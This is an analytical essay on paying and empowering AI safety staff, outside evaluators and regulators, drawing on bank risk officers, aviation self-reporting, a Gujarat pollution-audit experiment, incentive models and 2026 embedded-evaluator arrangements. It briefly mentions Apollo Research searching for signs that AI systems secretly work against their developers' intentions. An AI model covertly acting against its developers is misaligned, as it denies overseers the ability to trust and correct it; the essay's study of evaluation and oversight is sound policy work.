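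Neither study can show that the risk officer made the difference. A bank whose directors already worry about risk is more likely to give its risk officer a good salary and access to the board, and it might have done better than other banks even with a weaker risk officer. Caution also looks best in a financial crisis, and the same banks may have turned away profitable business during a boom.

Separation can also go too far. A safety team with no share in a launch's success has less reason to care about needless delays, and engineers may stop telling it things. It might then learn of a problem only a week before the launch, when stopping is most expensive. Companies could avoid some of these problems by deciding the team's pay and promotions separately while having it work alongside the engineers every day. But if everyone owns shares in the company, safety staff with separate bonuses still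 have much of their financial interest in the launch.

### Immunity for people who report their own mistakes

Suppose an engineer discovers that she left a test system connected to the internet. She can report it and take the blame, or fix it and say nothing. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of being found out, and a penalty of 100 if she is, her expected penalty for silence is 10. If she cares only about her own penalties, she reports the mistake only if the penalty for reporting is below 10. Immunity reduces that penalty to zero. Once she reports, the company can fix the same fault elsewhere, which should prevent later harms without making anyone more reluctant to release safe systems.

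American aviation gives limited protection to pilots who report their own violations. A pilot who breaks a rule can send a report to NASA within ten days. If the aviation regulator later learns of the violation from another source, it will normally waive the fine or licence suspension. The pilot doesn't get this protection if the violation was deliberate, if it involved a crime or an accident, or if the regulator has found another violation by the pilot in the past five years.

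These limits address the objection that people will be careless if they can escape punishment by confessing. They also restrict the reward to reports made before the pilot can be sure whether anyone else noticed the mistake. The scheme has collected a very large number of reports, but it's hard to say how many accidents it has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control were improving at the same time.

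An AI company could offer safety staff immunity for a misconfigured test, a missed alert or a wrong risk estimate. It would be harder to agree on whether immunity should cover deliberate acts, such as sharing details with an outside researcher. OpenAI suspected the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 of doing this.

A formal promise of immunity won't help much if people keep quiet for other reasons. The management scholar Amy Edmondson told the National Academies workshop that people also hold back because of hierarchy, or because they fear seeming incompetent or negative. A manager who thanks people for bad news might remove those fears.

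### Protection for people who raise concerns

Whistleblower laws protect people who report what others have done. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of the largest AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and tell their directors about reports every quarter.

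If a dismissed employee can show that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps someone whose employer gives a vague reason. But these special rules don't cover engineers outside the safety team, and the law doesn't protect a researcher who takes her worries to a journalist or an independent evaluator. The reported danger must also be enormous, which excludes many useful early warnings.

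The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect contractors and former staff as well as current employees, and in some circumstances they protect people who go to the press, for instance when the authorities have failed to act. They apply to breaches of the law, so somebody who reports a legal release as reckless may get no protection.

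Legal protection makes speaking up safer, but it doesn't make anyone listen. In the earlier example, an employee who feared punishment and expected to be ignored spoke up only if the risk was above 55%. Halving the punishment she expects would lower that threshold to 30%, while persuading her that the company will listen half the time would lower it to 15%. On these numbers, a board member who reads the reports would encourage her to speak up more than better legal protection would.

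Whistleblowers in other industries have often fared badly. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person lost the job, left under pressure or ended up with very different duties. Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in health care, where the law can give whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% elsewhere. Rewards may therefore work better than protection alone, although health care differs from other industries in many ways. In AI, a large reward could also attract so many weak reports that good ones get missed, as happens when banks report every transfer.

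### Would rewards crowd out conscience?

Many people take safety jobs because they want to prevent harm, and a bonus might change how they see the work. Someone who once refused to approve a doubtful system because she thought approving it was wrong may start considering how a refusal would affect her score. Cole and colleagues doubt that this objection applies to loan officers. They cite a theory that rewards weaken people's own motivation only if the employer knows something that the worker doesn't. Workers then take a generous bonus as a sign that the job is harder or more unpleasant than it looks.

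Their experiment can't settle the matter because it had no unpaid group of officers for comparison. AI companies may also fit the theory better than banks do. Executives know more than a tester does about the schedule, the competition and what other teams have found, so she might infer from a large bonus for finishing a safety review on time that the company cares more about the date than the answer. That is a reason to keep rewards small and not to base them on which way she decides. A modest prize for accurate forecasts seems less likely to insult a conscientious tester than a payment for each system she clears.

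### What AI companies have tried

AI companies have mostly adopted protections and separate committees. In 2024 OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay a release over safety concerns, published a policy on raising concerns, and set up an anonymous hotline. In its safety policy of the same year, Anthropic created a way for staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep them from raising safety concerns in public. California now requires every large developer to have an anonymous reporting channel.

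These measures mainly make it easier to ask for an intervention. Companies have published much less about how they pay and judge the people who might ask. No leading developer appears to have said publicly that it scores its safety staff's forecasts, reviews a sample of delays as well as releases, or keeps safety staff's bonuses separate from launches, though some may do so privately. Scoring forecasts would probably be the easiest to try, since testers already guess informally what their tests will find, and a company could record those guesses for a year before tying any pay to their accuracy.

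## How could evaluators and regulators be paid and empowered so that they err less?

A company that treats its own safety staff well can still hire a lenient outsider to check their work. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from an experiment in India that made pollution auditors independent of the factories they audited.

### Auditors chosen by lottery

The state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, as they report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

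Each of these factories got a randomly chosen auditor. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900 at the time), which covered the measurements and left a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made surprise visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how close their readings were to the engineers'. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

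Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than a proper one would usually cost, so some auditors probably took no readings at all. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory meeting a limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%.

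The factories responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old system. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this gap. Limiting the influence of the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

There is little sign that the auditors exaggerated pollution for fear of missing it. Their average reading was still slightly below the engineers'. The bonus rewarded accuracy, so exaggerating should not have raised an auditor's pay. However, the formula averaged the gaps across pollutants, so an auditor could have offset an understated reading with an overstated one.

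Duflo and colleagues introduced the lottery, the flat fee and the rechecks together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They had too few factories to test each part separately, and some parts would probably do little alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no rechecks can take the money without auditing more accurately. With rechecks but no lottery, auditors would still want to please the factory because it could hire somebody else next year.

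The bonus was introduced a year later, so its separate effect can be roughly estimated. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. Another change at the same time could explain the jump, but only if it affected just the factories in the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the overall result.

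A government could copy much of this for AI. It could charge developers a levy, use the money to pay evaluators, choose each evaluator by lottery from a qualified list, and have a second team repeat one test in five. A lottery offers less protection if there are few evaluators, because each will expect to be assigned the same developers again. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. Where that is expensive, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

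Rechecks would be harder to use for AI systems than for chimneys, because two teams testing the same AI system can honestly disagree, while two engineers who sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar readings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test. A recheck could show that an evaluator skipped a test or misreported it, but not whether the test measures the danger.

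### Would paying evaluators for vigilance cause false alarms?

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) proposes "vigilant incentives", under which a government would pay every evaluator but take the money back from any it found had missed unsafe behaviour. The paper argues from a mathematical model that offering evaluators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch would backfire when the government can't tell good evaluators from bad ones.

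In the model, each auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools, which cost 1 unit. With them it catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and without them it never does. Companies see the auditor's choice and then decide whether to take precautions, which slow them down in a race to market. Some companies are always safe, some never are, and some are safe only if their auditor has good tools. The table shows the auditor's profit when the payment or bounty is 1.2.

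| How companies behave | What the government offers | Good auditor | Poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a good auditor | Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | Vigilant payment | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | Vigilant payment | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | Vigilant payment | −0.57 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a good auditor deters companies from unsafe behavior, so it has nobody to catch and can't recover the cost of its tools. Under the vigilant payment, a good auditor keeps its 1.2, while a poor auditor lets unsafe companies through and has to return the money. The vigilant payment therefore works if it is larger than the extra cost of good tools.

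If every company is safe anyway, auditors have no reason to buy the tools, and unsafe behaviour can return once they stop buying them. If companies are unsafe whoever audits them, even a good auditor usually loses the payment, because the formula in effect requires it to catch both of two competing companies and it has only a 36% chance of doing so. Auditors then give up, which Bova considers partly an advantage. Companies tend to ignore good auditors when the risk is low and speed is valuable, and slowing them down then would be over-intervention. A government inspector who never gave up would prevent more unsafe behaviour but would also hold back more companies that society would rather leave alone.

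The model can't show whether vigilant payments cause false alarms, because its auditors never accuse a safe company. If they could, an auditor that bought no tools and called every company unsafe would never miss anything, so it would keep the full 1.2, six times a good auditor's profit. Bova warns that bounties could tempt auditors to fake or exaggerate dangers, but a payment that auditors lose only by missing a danger could do the same. Developers would avoid such an auditor if they could choose their own, but that choice would mean auditors had to please developers again.

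The government could also take back part of the auditor's payment when an alarm proves false. Suppose it discovers half of all missed dangers and, by rechecking, a fifth of false alarms. If it takes back 0.76 for a missed danger and 0.1 for a false alarm, the auditor's expected penalties are 0.38 and 0.02. The first is 19 times the second, so if a missed danger also does 19 times as much damage as a false alarm, the auditor will raise the alarm at the right point, when the risk reaches 5%.

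But penalties this small wouldn't make auditors buy good tools. If one company in twenty is unsafe, an auditor that accuses every company expects to lose only 0.019 per company, while the tools cost 1. The government would also have to check that auditors had done the work, as the engineers did on their visits in Gujarat.

The proposal has other weaknesses. The payments had less effect when Bova reduced the number of AI companies from 50 to 10, and even fewer companies build the most advanced systems. Turning a fifth of the payment into a bounty made the scheme collapse, and the publicity evaluators already get for alarming findings may work like a bounty. The government also has to discover missed dangers by itself, and serious harm from AI may be too rare for it to learn much about any one evaluator.

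### A licence that unsafe developers wouldn't want

A regulator could instead make developers act on what they know about their own systems. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a developer pays an entry fee for a licence, and how much it may earn depends on how its system does in tests.

Suppose a developer must pay a $6 million fee to have its system tested and can earn $100 million if the system passes. If an unsafe system has at most a 6% chance of passing, its developer can't expect to profit, so it doesn't apply. A developer whose safe system has a 60% chance of passing expects to earn $60 million before the fee, so it applies. The burden of proof is on the developer, because it earns nothing if the result is inconclusive.

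The regulator can tolerate a test that wrongly passes some unsafe systems, as long as the share it passes is no higher than the fee divided by the most a developer can earn. More lucrative markets therefore need a better test or a bigger fee. If a developer could earn $40 billion and the test wrongly passed 5% of unsafe systems, the fee would have to be at least $2 billion.

Singh and colleagues tried this on two systems that classify photographed birds as land birds or water birds, with a fee of 15 and maximum earnings of 250. Earnings from the system that relied heavily on the background never covered the fee, while earnings from the one that relied on it less reached the maximum.

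The fee deters only developers who know that their system is unsafe. A developer who wrongly trusts its safeguards will pay and apply, and the unsafe system may pass the test. A rate of wrong passes low enough to deter those who know may still be far too high for a system that could help somebody build a biological weapon. Needless interventions are also a risk, and they would be hard to notice, because the developer of a safe system that is difficult to test may never apply.

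Singh and colleagues also prove that a regulator can't always attract every safe developer and deter every unsafe one. Apart from a technical condition about borderline cases, it can do both only if every random mixture of forbidden systems is also forbidden. Checklists often don't meet this requirement. Suppose a checklist requires a system to block more than 75% of dangerous requests in both biology and cybersecurity. One system blocks 100% in biology and 60% in cybersecurity, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A developer that sends each request to one of them at random blocks 80% in both fields and passes, without improving either system.

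An attacker can repeat a request until it reaches the weaker system, even though 80% protection is arguably what the rule required. If the regulator instead set a minimum for the average of the two scores, each system would pass by itself, because its strength in one field would make up for its weakness in the other.

### Who has to prove what, and for how long?

The burden of proof matters most when the tests are inconclusive. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to allow a release, and one in ten systems of this kind would do serious harm. As before, a needless stop counts as a loss of 1 and a missed danger as a loss of 19. The tests are inconclusive for 40% of dangerous systems and 35% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 systems, that is 40 dangerous and 315 harmless ones, so a system with inconclusive tests has about an 11% chance of being dangerous.

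| Rule after an inconclusive test | Missed dangers | Needless stops | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator must prove danger, so the release goes ahead | 40 | 0 | 760 |
| The developer must prove safety, so the release stops | 0 | 315 | 315 |
| The regulator orders a 45-day halt and tests again | 8 | 63 | 267 |

The last row assumes that the second round of tests is right 80% of the time, and that the halt adds a loss of 0.2 for each system the regulator then releases. The temporary order produces the smallest loss here, but moving the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer removes more than half of the loss by itself.

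If only one system in a hundred were dangerous, the risk after an inconclusive test would be about 1%. Stopping all such systems would then cause a loss of about 346, compared with 76 for releasing them. It therefore makes sense to put the burden of proof on developers for the most dangerous kinds of system and leave it on the regulator for the rest.

A temporary order helps only if new tests are run while it is in force. If the 45 days pass without new tests and the releases then go ahead, the total loss is 831, which is worse than releasing everything at once. If the order lapses automatically, the developer can gain by giving testers as little access as possible until then. If it lasts until the tests are finished, the developer has a reason to help, but the regulator can take as long as it likes. A compromise would be to count only the days on which testers have full access toward the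 order's time limit.

Review deadlines make officials decide sooner, as they did at the FDA, but whether any extra mistakes are missed dangers or needless delays depends partly on what happens when officials miss the deadline. If the release then goes ahead automatically, an overworked office will miss dangers. If the release still has to wait for a decision, the office will hold up harmless systems, and the deadline won't help developers much.

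### Fixed limits or judgement?

Setting a limit before anyone sees the test results makes it harder for a developer or an official to move it when a launch is at stake. But people can still report results that fall just below the limit. In Gujarat, auditors under the old system reported 73% of their particle readings as between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. An AI evaluator could similarly keep reporting risks just below the level that triggers an intervention.

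Fixed rules also make poor use of what officials know. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment in Gujarat, which doubled the rate of inspections at some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator normally concentrated on factories it suspected, visiting some ten times a year and half of all factories less than once a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, even though it had poor information about which factories were polluting.

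The two experiments suggest using a lottery to assign evaluators, so that developers can't choose friendly ones, and using officials' judgement to direct evaluators to the systems that look most dangerous. Officials would still need to make some random checks to find out whether they had been suspicious of the wrong companies.

Graduated powers let officials act when they have doubts but can't justify a ban. Gujarat's regulator could send a letter, issue a formal citation, threaten closure, or have a factory's electricity cut off. It rarely went beyond a citation for factories just over the pollution limit, but it threatened to close or cut off power to more than 70% of those at over ten times the limit. When the audits became more honest, the dirtiest factories cleaned up, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. That may be a good result if the worst polluters do most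 of the harm. But officials who want to avoid conflict could keep sending letters when they should order a stop.

A second body with the power to seek a halt would reduce missed dangers but increase false alarms. Suppose two bodies judge independently, and each spots half of all dangerous systems and wrongly objects to a tenth of harmless ones. If either can halt a release, together they miss 25% of the dangerous systems and stop 19% of the harmless ones. If both must agree, they miss 75% and stop 1%. With one dangerous system in ten and the same losses as before, the total loss per 1,000 systems is 1,040 with only one body, 646 if either of the two can act, and 1,434 if both must agree. In practice the second body adds less, because both will often rely on the same tests. If the second body has to convince a judge before anything stops, the judge can reject some of the false alarms.

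### Do embedded evaluators have the right incentives?

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic can't block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of how its systems are built, and METR can tell readers whether it thinks the removals were justified.

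These terms deal with one of the main ways a developer can distort what the public learns, but Anthropic still chose the evaluator and can presumably decline to invite it back. Nobody seems to have the job of rechecking METR's work. METR also can't stop anything itself, so if it finds a danger, it has to persuade Anthropic to act, or publish its findings and hope that somebody else will.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. UA.News describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer, for example by not holding shares in it or taking its money.

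A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess. Accenture, a consulting company, doesn't seem to meet that standard. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Even if Accenture's fee doesn't depend on its findings, a harsh report could endanger a much larger business relationship.

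OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to look for signs that systems secretly work against their developers' intentions. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

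That restriction could hide the doubts employees find hardest to prove. But it also protects OpenAI from rumours, and readers will at least know that something is missing. thezvi approves of the four choices but argues that the access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks, but Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners. He expects METR's researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. If so, their access will help them catch dangers only in the areas they manage to examine, and a favourable report could also reassure people about areas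 they haven't examined.

### A voluntary accord, compulsory audits and insurance

The heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow people's intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would get or whom they would report to. Funding could matter a good deal, since paying auditors from a central fund was one of the changes that together made auditors more honest in Gujarat.

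Illinois will require audits from 2028. This should prevent developers from going without an auditor, but it won't make the auditor honest if developers can choose and pay whoever they like. Gujarat's old system was also compulsory, and a factory that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity.

A registry of auditors, such as California's, can help developers find qualified people and may help officials exclude bad ones, but registration is unlikely to be enough. Gujarat's auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and they couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report. False reporting was still widespread because hardly anyone checked the readings. Illinois and California could both add random rechecks without setting up a new regulator. If the rechecks looked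 for exaggerated dangers as well as understated ones, they would discourage both.

Liability insurance can discourage both too much and too little intervention without anyone having to recheck decisions. An insurer has to pay claims if it underestimates a danger and may lose the customer to a cheaper rival if it overestimates it. If developers had to buy insurance before releasing a system, insurers would have a reason to pay for accurate tests, and a developer with a safer system would get a lower premium.

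An insurer cares about harm only up to the limit of its policy. Suppose a release could do $10 billion of damage, the policy covers $500 million, and fixing the fault first would cause a delay costing $50 million. The delay is worthwhile for society if the risk is above 0.5%. But a fair premium would be less than $50 million until the risk reaches 10%, so below that level a developer that compares only these two costs would buy the insurance and go ahead. A higher policy limit would narrow this gap, but insurers may refuse to cover a catastrophe that could bankrupt them. They also have few past AI disasters to base premiums on, so at first they would have to rely on the same evaluators as everyone else.
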